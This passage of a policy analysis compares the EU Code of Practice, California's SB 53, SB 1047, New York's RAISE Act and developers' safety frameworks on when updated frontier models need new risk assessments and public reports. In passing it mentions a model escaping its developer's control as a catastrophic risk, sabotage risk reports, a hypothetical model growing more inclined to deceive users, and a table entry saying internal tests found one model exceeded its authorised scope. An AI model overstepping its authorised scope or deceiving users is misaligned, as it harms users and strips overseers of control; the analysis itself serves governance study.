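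The argument against the chain is slightly stronger. The company's reply explains why the release is lawful, but a model can be lawful to release without being a sound reference model for others. The passage on completing exempted parts is also hard to reconcile with the idea that nothing was missing. Still, a signatory could take the other view in good faith. The AI Office could settle the matter by stating that a reference model must have undergone every part of the assessment for the risk in question. A model with full cyber testing could then still serve as a reference for cyberattacks alone.

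Such guidance wouldn't address references from before July 2025. They qualify because of their date, so a company can compare any number of new models directly with Heron 4 without ever bringing in an outside evaluator. At least the reference stays fixed, so the new models can't drift far above Heron 4's level.

### When a reference model loses its status

A safe reference model can lose that status, for instance when an incident gives reasonable grounds to believe that its risk is unacceptable. For each model that relied on it, the signatory then has six months to find another safe reference model or apply the full Code, including the parts of the assessment the signatory had skipped or reduced.

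Suppose Heron's maker released Heron 5 Medium in October 2026 with Heron 5.5 as its safe reference model for cyberattacks. On 3 November, the company learns that Heron 5.5 played a role in a serious attack. If Heron 5.5 loses that status the same day, the company has until 3 May 2027 to find another reference model or complete the missing work on Heron 5 Medium. The original Heron 5 might replace it if Heron 5 Medium is no more capable than Heron 5 and the incident doesn't also cast doubt on Heron 5.

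Six months is a reasonable time to find evaluators and complete a careful assessment. But if the incident undermines the reasons for accepting Heron 5 Medium's own risk, the company may have to update its Model Report much sooner. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it must restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, even if the six months haven't ended. The six months are mainly useful when the earlier model may no longer qualify as a safe reference model but there is no sign yet of a problem with the newer one.

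The delays could also add up in a chain. If the original reference model loses its status, the first successor has six months to undergo a full assessment. If that successor is found unacceptable only at the end of the six months, the second gets another six, and the tenth could wait five years for its full assessment. The AI Office would be very unlikely to accept such a timetable, because evidence against the first model would often be evidence against its near-copies too. But the Code does not specify the date on which a reference model loses its status, so the signatory makes the initial decision about when the six months begin.

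Outsiders may never learn that a signatory has used the relief. The signatory gives its justification in the Model Report, which it sends to the AI Office, and it doesn't have to publish a summary for a model that qualifies for every risk.

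## Substantially modified versions in California's SB 53 and other state laws

The enacted text of California's SB 53, *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (California Legislature, 2025), requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". Under the EU Code, by contrast, most of what a signatory writes about an updated model goes to the AI Office, and the public sees at most a summary.

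SB 53 requires the same report for a new frontier model and for a substantially modified version of an existing one. California can therefore avoid deciding whether a point release is a new model or a modified old one, a question the European Commission answers with its pre-training rule, and need only decide whether a modification is substantial. The Legislature defined "deploy", "frontier model" and "property", but not "new" or "substantially modified".

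A developer deploys a model by giving outsiders access to use it, change it, copy it or build it into other software. Access given mainly for testing or development doesn't count, so a company can send an updated model to outside evaluators without publishing anything. Internal use doesn't require a published report either, but large frontier developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from it, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries are exempt from public records requests.

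### What the report contains

Most frontier developers only have to include basic product information in the transparency report. They must give their website, a way to contact them, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A developer with annual revenue of $500 million or less, including its affiliates' revenue, doesn't have to discuss risk in the report.

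Large frontier developers, those above that figure, must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk under their own safety framework, the results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and other steps they took to follow the framework. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a certain kind, such as expert help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control. Developers can put all this in the system card or model card they already publish at a release.

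The report summarises the assessments required by the developer's framework. SB 53 doesn't separately require a new assessment for each substantial modification. If the framework allows the developer to rely on tests from February for a version released in September, the September report can summarise those tests. The developer would have to be honest about relying on the earlier tests, because the act bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

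### Later training counts towards 10^26

SB 53 is clearer about which compute counts. A model's total starts with its original training run. The developer must then add the compute it spends on later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" of an earlier model.

Suppose Heron's maker trains a larger model, Heron Max, with 7 × 10^25 operations. This is below California's threshold, so the company can release it without a transparency report. A year later it adds 4 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning and sells the result as Heron Max 2:

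7 × 10^25 + 4 × 10^25 = 1.1 × 10^26

Heron Max 2 is a frontier model. The added training crosses the compute threshold three quarters of the way through, but the company probably becomes a frontier developer on the day that training begins, because the definition covers anyone who has started training a frontier model and intends to use enough compute. From then on, the company has to report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. The transparency report is due only when customers get Heron Max 2.

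The company would have only a weak technical argument for avoiding the report. It could argue that Heron Max 2 is not a modified version of an existing *frontier* model, because the model it modifies was not a frontier model, and that it is not new either, because it is a modification. But Heron Max 2 is the first frontier model in its line, which makes it new in an ordinary sense, and the Legislature instructed courts to construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes.

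The update that first takes a model over the threshold therefore requires a report, even if the update is tiny. For a model already trained with 9.9 × 10^25 operations, an extra 2 × 10^24 is enough. Later updates require a report only if they are substantial. Updates that leave a model below the threshold don't require one, so Heron 5's developer could give it a command line in California without any report.

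The count also seems to apply to each set of weights separately. The original Heron Max stays outside the act after Heron Max 2 comes out, because its training never exceeded 10^26. The Commission, by contrast, treats the two as one model with one total. Counting this way also makes branches easier to handle. If the company adds 2 × 10^25 to Heron Max for a chatbot and another 2 × 10^25 for a programming tool, each product has a total of 9 × 10^25, and the better view is that neither is a frontier model.

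The law is less clear when a second company does the later training. Suppose a start-up downloads an open model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and adds 2 × 10^25 of its own. The total is again 1.1 × 10^26. But the duties fall on a frontier developer, defined as a person who "has used, or intends to use" more than the threshold amount, and neither company has used that much. On a literal reading, the result is a frontier model with no frontier developer, so nobody has to publish a report about it.

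The alternative reading is that the start-up inherits the original developer's compute, since the count includes the original training run. This closes the gap, but oddly, anyone who spent an afternoon fine-tuning a frontier model with published weights would become a frontier developer, with a duty to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The Legislature says in its findings that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, so the literal reading is probably right despite the gap.

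### Deciding whether a modification is substantial

Once Heron Max 2 is on the market, how SB 53 treats later updates to it depends on the phrase "substantially modified," which the law does not define. An earlier California law, AB 2013 of 2024, defines a similar term. It requires developers to publish documentation about training data whenever they release a generative AI system or a "substantial modification" to one, which includes updates that materially change the system's functionality or performance, including through retraining or fine-tuning. The California Legislature's lawyers mention this requirement in the summary that precedes SB 53.

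A court could borrow AB 2013's definition for SB 53, but it doesn't have to. AB 2013 is about the data that went into a system, while SB 53 is about catastrophic risk, and an update can make a model much better at translation without affecting that risk. The Legislature also could have referred to the older definition in SB 53, but didn't. A definition closer to SB 53's purpose would treat an update as substantial if it could make the risk summary in the last transparency report wrong. Under that test, training that improves the model's hacking skills would be a substantial modification, but fine-tuning it to give shorter answers would not.

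Giving a model a command line is a harder case because it doesn't change the weights. A developer could argue that it modified the product and not the model, since the act treats "other software" as separate from the model. For instance, the act excludes harm that a model and other software cause together if the model's own contribution was immaterial. But the act defines an AI model broadly, as an "engineered or machine-based system", and a system can change when its maker connects new tools. Given the instruction to construe the act liberally, a developer that gives a frontier model access to live computer systems should assume that it needs a new report.

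SB 53 doesn't specify which existing model to compare a modified version with, so successive small updates raise the same difficulty as under the Code. The sensible choice is again the version described in the last published report, because that is the one the public has read about.

### A test that each developer writes for itself

The Legislature required large frontier developers to describe in their safety frameworks how they determine when their models are "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". Each developer therefore sets the initial standard for when it must publish reports on modified models.

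"Substantially modified" is better read as having its own meaning that a court can enforce, with the criteria in a company's framework serving only to disclose its process. The alternative reading is that the Legislature delegated the question, so a company that follows its own published criteria has met its duty. But every frontier developer has to publish reports for substantially modified models, while only large ones must have a framework. If the phrase were defined only by the framework, it would have no meaning for a smaller developer.

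In practice, the developer's criteria will still matter a lot. The attorney general is unlikely to sue a developer that published sensible criteria in advance and followed them, and a judge with no statutory definition to apply would probably find them useful. Criteria that no reasonable person could defend, such as a promise to publish a report only after a new pre-training run, would give the developer much less protection.

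Two other provisions help make the criteria enforceable. A large frontier developer must comply with its framework and can be penalized if it doesn't. It also must not make materially false or misleading statements about how it implements or complies with the framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

Suppose Heron's maker writes in its framework that it will publish a new report whenever a model gains a tool that lets it act on a live computer system, then releases the command line for Heron Max 2 without a new report. The attorney general doesn't need to argue about what "substantially" means, because the company has broken its own rule. If the company also claimed on its website that all its releases follow the framework, that claim is a second violation. Not publishing the report may be a third, though a court might not let the attorney general count one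 omission twice.

Now suppose the company had written that it considers all relevant factors and publishes a report when appropriate. It would be very hard to show that the company had broken this promise, and almost as hard to show that a statement about keeping it was false. The act therefore gives companies a reason to write vague criteria. A careful company that commits to a number risks penalties that a vaguer rival avoids. The main pressure to be specific comes from readers, who can compare the published framework with those of other companies. But a developer may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, as long as it describes and justifies the redaction.

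A company can also change its criteria. It has 30 days to publish a material change to its framework and the justification for it. Heron's maker could loosen its criteria on 1 June, release an update without a report on 2 June, and publish the looser criteria on 1 July. This is lawful under the delegation reading. Under the better reading, the company must still publish a report if the June update was substantial, regardless of the criteria in its framework that day.

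The attorney general may find out about an unreported update from the company's own staff. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report their employer to the attorney general with reasonable cause to believe it has violated the act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for such concerns.

The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and is capped at $1 million, which is 0.005% of annual revenue for a company that makes $20 billion a year. Only large frontier developers can be fined under this provision. Smaller frontier developers must also publish reports for their substantially modified models, but the act sets no civil penalty if they don't.

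### How the phrase moved through the Legislature

The Legislature had several chances to define the phrase, which was already in the bill by 8 July 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, describes a version in which developers had to explain when a model was modified enough "to conduct additional assessments and publish a transparency report". That wording assumed that a substantial modification would lead to new tests as well as a new report. The final text keeps only the disclosure and leaves the decision about new tests to the company.

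The July version also required developers to describe their criteria "in specific detail". The final September version only requires them to describe how they "approach" the matter, which makes a vague answer easier to defend. But it adds a requirement that developers comply with their rules, which the July version already required them to write, implement and publish.

The July amendments included a remedy for vague criteria. From 2030, an independent auditor would have checked every year whether a large developer had substantially complied with its safety rules, and listed any instances in which the rules were too unclear to tell. The auditor would likely have flagged a promise to publish reports "when appropriate". The bill's author later dropped the audits.

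The clause on counting compute first appears in the same set of amendments, where it covered later modifications to an earlier model without specifying who made them. The final text limits it to modifications "the developer applies". This supports the view that a developer doesn't have to count compute that others use to modify its model after release, but it does little to clarify how the clause applies to a start-up that builds on someone else's weights.

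The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second analysis of the bill, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), for a hearing on 11 September, lists other changes made to meet opposition. Most importantly for updates, the bill no longer covered foundation models below the compute threshold. Under the July version, a company that had trained one model above 10^26 operations could have owed reports on its smaller models too, if its safety rules covered them. Heron Mini might have been one of those models. Under the final act, each model has to pass the threshold itself, so a small distilled model is normally not covered, however often its developer updates it.

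Neither analysis explains what makes a modification substantial. The committee's staff repeated the phrase in their summaries and wrote mostly about audits, penalties, incident reports and whistleblowers. The analyses therefore give a court little evidence of what the Legislature intended.

The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, all trade groups, wrote to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that companies routinely fine-tune other developers' models in ways that could increase risk. They wanted the bill to state that a frontier developer has no obligations for models that unaffiliated parties have substantially modified. LegiScan's record of the bill, *CA SB53* (2025), shows no amendment after 5 September. The Assembly passed the bill on 12 September by 59 votes to 7, the Senate agreed the next day, and Governor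 Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September.

The groups' request would have changed little for transparency reports. That duty arises when a frontier developer deploys a modified version, and a developer doesn't deploy a version that an unrelated party makes and sells. The groups had a reasonable point about incident reports, though. A frontier developer must report critical safety incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models", and the final act leaves open whether a modified copy still counts as its model.

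### SB 1047's numerical line

A year earlier, the California Legislature had tried to use numerical thresholds to define when a modified model counts as a new one. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have put its heaviest duties on developers of "covered models", those trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have needed a safety protocol and a way to shut the model down. The bill therefore needed a rule for when modifying a covered model created another one.

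Under the 5 June 2024 version of the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024), a fine-tuned model remained a derivative of the original unless the fine-tuning used more than 25% of the original's training compute. By July the Legislature had replaced this percentage with a fixed amount. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024), fine-tuned copies counted as derivatives if the fine-tuning took less than 3 × 10^25 operations. In AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, a copy of the bill in a database of AI legislation, fine-tuning a covered model with at least that many operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, created a covered model.

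For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the relative and fixed thresholds are close, at 2.5 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^25. For one trained with 10^27, the relative threshold rises to 2.5 × 10^26 while the fixed threshold stays at 3 × 10^25. The European Commission's draft thresholds of April 2025 had the same weakness of not scaling with the original model's compute. The Commission later moved in the opposite direction, from fixed amounts to a relative threshold. SB 1047's definition also made no exception for a company that fine-tuned its own model, whereas the Commission applies its threshold only to modifications by other companies.

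The cost condition would have mattered only if computing became much cheaper. The chips that Heron's maker uses each do about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, so 3 × 10^25 operations take about 21 million chip-hours. That much computing would have cost less than $10 million only at a price below about 48 cents per chip-hour.

As Foley & Lardner explain, developers could not have made either a covered model or a derivative available for commercial or public use if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or enable a critical harm. But the duties that came before training would have applied only to covered models.

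The numerical thresholds would have made some cases easy to decide but led to the wrong result in others. If the developer of a covered model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations used another 5.3% for reasoning training, the share that turned DeepSeek's V3 into R1, the added training would take about 1.1 × 10^25 operations. That is well below both thresholds, so the result would have been a derivative even if its scores on dangerous tasks had doubled. A model given any number of new tools would also have remained a derivative. In the June version, the California Legislature counted access to tools and the removal of safeguards among "posttraining modifications", but only fine-tuning could take a model out of the derivative class. Under SB 53, both the reasoning training and the new tools could be substantial modifications.

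SB 53 also handles Heron Max 2 better than SB 1047 would have. The original model, trained with 7 × 10^25 operations, was never a covered model, so SB 1047's fine-tuning clause would not have applied to the extra 4 × 10^25. The definition in AGORA's copy of SB 1047 doesn't mention adding later training to the original run. The company could have argued that neither run was large enough, but SB 53's counting clause rules that out.

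SB 1047's compute threshold had the advantage of predictability. A developer could have known before starting an update whether it would cross the threshold, and an outsider with access to the compute records could have checked. Under SB 53, an outsider has to judge whether a change was substantial, usually starting from the developer's own account of it.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, while SB 53 was still in committee. For model updates, the most important difference between the two bills was SB 53's transparency report for deployed models. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists this report as a key difference, so the version New York passed in June had no equivalent that an update could trigger. Its penalties were much larger than SB 53's, at up to $10 million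 for a first violation of its transparency rules and up to $30 million for later ones. It gave developers 72 hours to report a critical incident, compared with 15 days in California.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to bring it closer to SB 53. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It keeps the 72-hour deadline but cuts the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. Its requirements for model updates appear to follow SB 53's, including the reliance on substantial modification. If so, the same undefined phrase will apply to developers in two states, and neither state's courts will have to follow the other's interpretation.

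| Law | What makes an update count | Who decides | When the duty falls due | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, large frontier developers | Substantial modification, or first crossing of 10^26 | The developer, by published criteria; a court if the attorney general sues | Report before or at deployment | $1 million per violation |
| SB 53, other frontier developers | The same | The developer, with no duty to publish criteria | Report before or at deployment | No civil penalty for a missing report |
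| SB 1047 (vetoed), later text | Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, costing over $10 million | The numbers, as the developer calculates them | Safety protocol before training | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% |
| RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | No transparency report for deployed models | Not applicable | Not applicable | $10 million, then $30 million |
| RAISE Act as amended | Appears to follow SB 53 | Appears to follow SB 53 | Duties apply from 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million |

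SB 1047's percentages applied to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. For a model that cost $100 million in compute, they would have been $10 million and $30 million.

Illinois followed with SB 315, which became law in July 2026. A developer can't assume that a report written for California meets its duties in another state. SB 53 overrides rules California cities and counties have adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, but its duties add to those in any other law. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts it. Without such a federal law, the safest course for a company that sells one product nationwide is to publish a report whenever the strictest state would require one.

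### Who could define the phrase

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to advise the Legislature, by 1 January 2027 and annually after that, on whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The definition of "frontier model" includes the rule on counting later training, so the department could propose clarifying how it applies to a start-up that builds on someone else's model. The review doesn't cover "substantially modified" because the act doesn't define the term.

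The department can only make recommendations. The July 2025 version of the bill would have let the attorney general change the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but the Legislature removed that power before passing the act. The Office of Emergency Services can issue regulations only on whether a federal incident-reporting standard may substitute for California's. No agency has express power to decide by regulation which updates need a transparency report.

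That leaves the Legislature and the courts, and only the attorney general can sue for a civil penalty. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must also report on critical safety incidents, and the attorney general must report on what whistleblowers have disclosed. Both reports will contain only anonymised and aggregated information, so they may show that employees have complained about missing reports, but the public won't learn from them which model had changed.

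## How developers decide which updates to assess, and what they publish

California requires large developers to publish their criteria for deciding when a modified model needs a new report, and signatories of the Code choose their own trigger points for lighter tests. In practice, the companies' safety frameworks therefore set the rule for most updates. Anthropic once used a numerical threshold for capability jumps, but dropped it in February 2026 in favour of regular reports and its own judgement. OpenAI's current framework has never relied on a numerical threshold, and its document for California and the EU is less strict than the Code in at least one respect.

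### Anthropic's test for a "notably more capable" model

Version 2.2 of the company's framework, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), split testing into two stages. A preliminary assessment, for new models and where necessary for existing ones, established whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through a comprehensive assessment. A model met that description in either of two cases:

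- It did better on automated tests in risk-relevant fields, by an amount equal to at least four times the effective compute.
- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out its capabilities had accumulated.

The Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, could also order a comprehensive assessment at their discretion. Otherwise the model needed no further testing.

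Effective compute expresses a gain in performance as the increase in training compute that would normally produce it. Heron 5 took 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Suppose Heron 5.5 scores as well on hacking and biology tests as the company would expect from a scaled-up Heron 5 trained with

4 × 4.1 × 10^25 ≈ 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP

Heron 5.5 then meets the fourfold test, even if its own extra training added only a tenth to the original compute. This makes effective compute much better suited to updates than a count of operations. DeepSeek's R1 added at most about 5% to V3's compute but scored roughly twice as high as V3 on competition mathematics. A similar gain on a dangerous skill might well have met the fourfold test. But someone first has to estimate how test scores change with compute, which Anthropic described as an open research question.

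The choice of reference model was also good, because only a comprehensive assessment reset the comparison. This prevented the gradual drift that a chain of safe reference models might allow under the Code. For example, if a company releases four updates, each with 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before, the total gain is 1.5³ ≈ 3.4 after three updates and 1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1 after four, so the fourth needs a comprehensive assessment.

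Anthropic measured the six months in calendar time because it had no way to measure the effect of better prompts, tools and fine-tuning directly. Its original 2023 policy set the interval at three months. Anthropic (2026) says on its policy page that it once finished its evaluations three days late, and gives this as one reason for the longer interval. It also found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model try a task several times and keeping the best answer. Hurried tests tend to underestimate a model, so a longer interval may have been worth it.

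The test was weakest for changes outside the weights. If Heron 5 gets a command line, the new tool counts towards the six months. But it triggers an immediate comprehensive assessment only if the automated tests use the tool and show a large gain, or if the officer intervenes.

### From single models to periodic Risk Reports

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced this system. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the company now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all of Anthropic's publicly deployed models and some internal ones. It gives a single judgement of overall risk, based on the models' capabilities, the ways they could cause a catastrophe and the safeguards in place. Anthropic still publishes system cards with new models, but a new model does not by itself lead to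 a new Risk Report.

Anthropic promises a separate risk analysis between reports when it releases a model it considers "significantly more capable" than any whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. For an internal model, it promises the analysis within 30 days of concluding that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

The policy doesn't define "significantly" numerically. The reference model also changes more easily than before, because an analysis in a system card is enough to include a model in the comparison. Ten successive models could each improve slightly on the last without any of them needing an off-cycle analysis, provided each card analysed the relevant risks. The regular report limits this because it has to cover all ten within months.

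It may not cover them immediately, though, because each report describes the situation on a coverage date up to 30 days before publication. If that date is 1 July and Anthropic publishes on 31 July, a model released on 2 July can be missing from the report and first appear in the next one at the end of January, almost seven months after its release. Anthropic made this change in version 3.4 so that staff would not have to work very recent updates into a long document at short notice.

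The newer policy is better at catching changes in safeguards. Anthropic says it will either keep to the protections described in a Risk Report or track and report noteworthy deviations. If it loosened the filters around a model, that should appear in the next report even if the model's test scores stayed the same. The company must also review whether its decisions to use important internal models between reports still seem reasonable.

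Anthropic's policy requires outside review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, can request a review in other cases. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls the "highly capable" condition "a very high bar". To meet it, a model has to cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research, so an ordinary point release would not qualify.

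Anthropic handles California's SB 53 in a separate compliance framework, which it published on 19 December 2025. It was the first major developer to publish one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). In its announcement, Anthropic argued that developers should update their system cards "if models are substantially modified". This wording is close to SB 53's and no more precise.

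### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers a deployment, whether new or updated, if there is a "plausible chance" that it will reach a capability threshold and no existing Safeguards Report addresses the risks of that threshold. A Safeguards Report sets out the protections against those risks. The framework has two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It does not set a compute multiple or a fixed interval for retesting.

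The deployments OpenAI covers include every frontier model it plans to release, significant changes in how people can use an existing model (such as fine-tuning access, the release of weights or significant new features), and incremental updates or distilled models with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". The command line for Heron 5 could therefore require a new assessment as soon as it made the old report inapplicable, which is a clear advantage over Anthropic's earlier test.

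The clause on incremental updates is harder to apply, because a company can't know that an increase is unexpectedly large until it has tested the model. Running OpenAI's cheaper tests, called Scalable Evaluations, on every update would solve this, but the framework requires them only for models it already covers. In a footnote, OpenAI adds that a distilled, fine-tuned or quantised version of a model below the High threshold ordinarily needs no extra safety measures unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain in capability. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, decides unclear cases.

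Read literally, the main rule also leaves out some updates that make a model much more capable. Suppose Heron 5 has reached High for cybersecurity and has a Safeguards Report for that level. An update then doubles its success at hacking but leaves it nowhere near Critical. The rule doesn't cover the update, because a report already addresses the only threshold the model has reached or is close to reaching. OpenAI can still include the update as a frontier model, or because the change makes the old report inapplicable. But the first option depends on what counts as a "frontier model", which the framework does not define.

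OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May 2026 to explain how it meets SB 53 and the Code. In it, the company promises to update a Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to think that its reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold, much as Measure 7.6 requires. It also promises to consider every six months whether its most capable models need an updated report.

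OpenAI's exceptions to that six-monthly update are looser than the Code's. The Code lets a signatory skip the update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed. OpenAI's version requires only that capabilities "have not materially changed". If Heron 5 became more inclined to deceive its users, or got access to more systems, its maker could still skip the update under OpenAI's exception but not under the Code's. OpenAI would still have to update the report if the change materially undermined its case for accepting the risk. The Code applies to a signatory whatever its public summary says, so the full framework that OpenAI gives the AI Office may be stricter than the summary.

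OpenAI treats its Model Reports as the transparency reports that California's SB 53 requires, but it limits its rule on updating them to models subject to the EU's AI Act and never uses the phrase "substantially modified". The closest it comes to a criterion is a list of points at which it "may" run lighter tests, including when it releases an updated model. These statements don't make clear which updates OpenAI thinks require a new report in California. OpenAI does say that it publishes details of its assessments in system cards at launch, and according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a card with the required information is enough.

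### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The Future of Life Institute compared the frameworks that five companies had published by late 2025. For Google DeepMind, it took one rule from version 2.0, although version 3.0 had come out in September. Under that rule, a model that reaches an alert threshold on a test needs a response plan, which one or more internal safety councils review. Meta evaluates models continuously and then assesses the risk that remains after its safeguards. A leadership team decides whether to approve the release, ask for more tests or stop the release. xAI links its thresholds to scores on named benchmarks, but says that a model's expected benefits may outweigh the risks a benchmark reveals, so it could still release a model with a bad score.

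These rules mostly concern what happens after a test and are less helpful for deciding whether an update needs one. All these versions predate SB 53's requirement to explain that decision.

METR's example framework is a useful comparison because its drafters had no product to release. Under it, a company runs lighter tests at every doubling of effective compute, after each phase of post-training, and before giving the model new tools or more teams access to it. Anthropic's old threshold was a fourfold increase, or two doublings, so a model would get at least one extra check before reaching it. The company does a full assessment after a material change in the model's capabilities, propensities, configuration or affordances, or in the reasons for accepting its risk. The command line is a new tool, so Heron 5 would get a lighter test before the launch, whatever results anyone expected.

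METR says that the template does not reduce risks to acceptable levels and is not what METR would recommend if there were no legal requirements. The template leaves a blank for the company to justify its trigger points, although this is the part that most needs an argument.

| Framework | What prompts a fresh assessment or a response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025) | Fourfold gain in effective compute, or six months of accumulated improvements | Responsible Scaling Officer can order more |
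| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | Risk Report every three to six months; extra analysis for a significantly more capable model | Anthropic's judgement, with approval of reports by the chief executive and the officer |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | Plausible chance of reaching an unaddressed threshold; changed deployment conditions | Safety Advisory Group in unclear cases |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (2026) | Reasons for accepting risk materially undermined; check every six months | OpenAI's judgement |
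| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 | Alert threshold on a test calls for a response plan | Internal safety councils |
| Meta, version 1.1 (2025) | Continuous evaluation, then assessment of remaining risk | A leadership team |
| xAI, August 2025 | Thresholds linked to benchmark scores | No named body |
| METR's example (2025) | Lighter tests at each doubling of effective compute and before new tools; full assessment on material change or after six months | The company that adopts it |

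### What companies published with point releases

The frameworks leave so much to judgement that the companies' past practice is better evidence of which updates they think need assessing. The examples below range from a model released without a safety document to one the company decided not to release.

| Release | Date | Safety document | Dangerous-capability testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025, as an experimental model | Model card on 16 April | No card to consult for the first three weeks |
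| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | No system card | No results at release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | Full system card | Automated tests rerun; comprehensive assessment skipped |
| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | Model card | New results on biology, chemistry and hacking |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | Update to GPT-5's system card | Tests rerun in OpenAI's three fields; most safeguards carried over |
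| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | System card | Treated as High for cybersecurity as a precaution |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | System card, then a sabotage report on 10 February | New judgement on automated AI research |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October 2026, then shelved | None due without a release | Internal tests found that it exceeded its authorised scope |

Sonnet 4.5 is the clearest example of Anthropic's old test in use. According to the Future of Life Institute, the company concluded that the model was not notably more capable and so needed no comprehensive assessment. It still ran a broad set of automated tests, compared the results with those of earlier models and published a full system card. So a safety document's length is a poor indicator of how thoroughly the developer tested the model.

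When Anthropic launched Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities. Anthropic explained that it was becoming hard to rule out that its models could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and that the judgement had become more subjective than it liked. It concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but wrote the report anyway. That is a sensible way to treat an update close to one, although Anthropic published the report five days after it released the model.

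OpenAI presented GPT-5.2's safety document as an update to GPT-5's card, but stated in its training summary that GPT-5.2 does not modify an earlier model. These are compatible, since a model from a new training run can use its predecessor's safeguards. But a regulator can evidently learn little from a safety document's title about whether the model is new, and anyone who wants the full account of GPT-5.2's safeguards also has to read the GPT-5 card from four months earlier.

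Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Under its current policy, Anthropic decides whether a model needs a separate risk analysis by comparing it with every model it has already analysed, regardless of name or version number. For both releases, those models included Mythos 5, whose system card came out in June. Opus 5 could therefore be a large advance on Opus 4.6 and still need no extra analysis if Mythos 5 was about as capable. For Opus 5.5, the comparison would also include Opus 5 if that model's card analysed the relevant risks.

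Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash on 2 September. Flash models are the faster and cheaper models in the Gemini range. A developer can often argue that a small model is safe because it has already tested a stronger model in the same range. But United Daily News reported in October 2026 that Google had shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro. If a newer Flash model had overtaken the last Pro model that Google assessed in full, the results of that assessment would be of limited use.

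xAI, by then also known as SpaceXAI, released Grok 4.6 on 12 August and, 9to5Mac reported, claimed that its intelligence was on a par with that of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. A developer that advertises an update this way will find it hard to argue later that the modification was not substantial. Such a claim is also a good reason to rerun tests for catastrophic risk, although benchmarks of general ability do not measure that risk directly.

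### Missing and late documents

The best-known complaints date from 2025, before SB 53 or the Code applied. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, it told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that a card would follow when the model became generally available. Calling a release experimental may still have some value in California, where access mainly for testing does not count as deployment, but it is a weak excuse if the public can use the product for everyday work.

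OpenAI told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 would have no separate system card because it was not a frontier model. The next day, the company published its current Preparedness Framework, which lists "every frontier model" among the releases it covers. Outsiders had no definition to check OpenAI's claim against, and no system card to look to for evidence. There is a reasonable case for spending less time on a model that is weaker than others already on sale. Under SB 53, though, a new model above the compute threshold would need a report even if its developer already had a better model.

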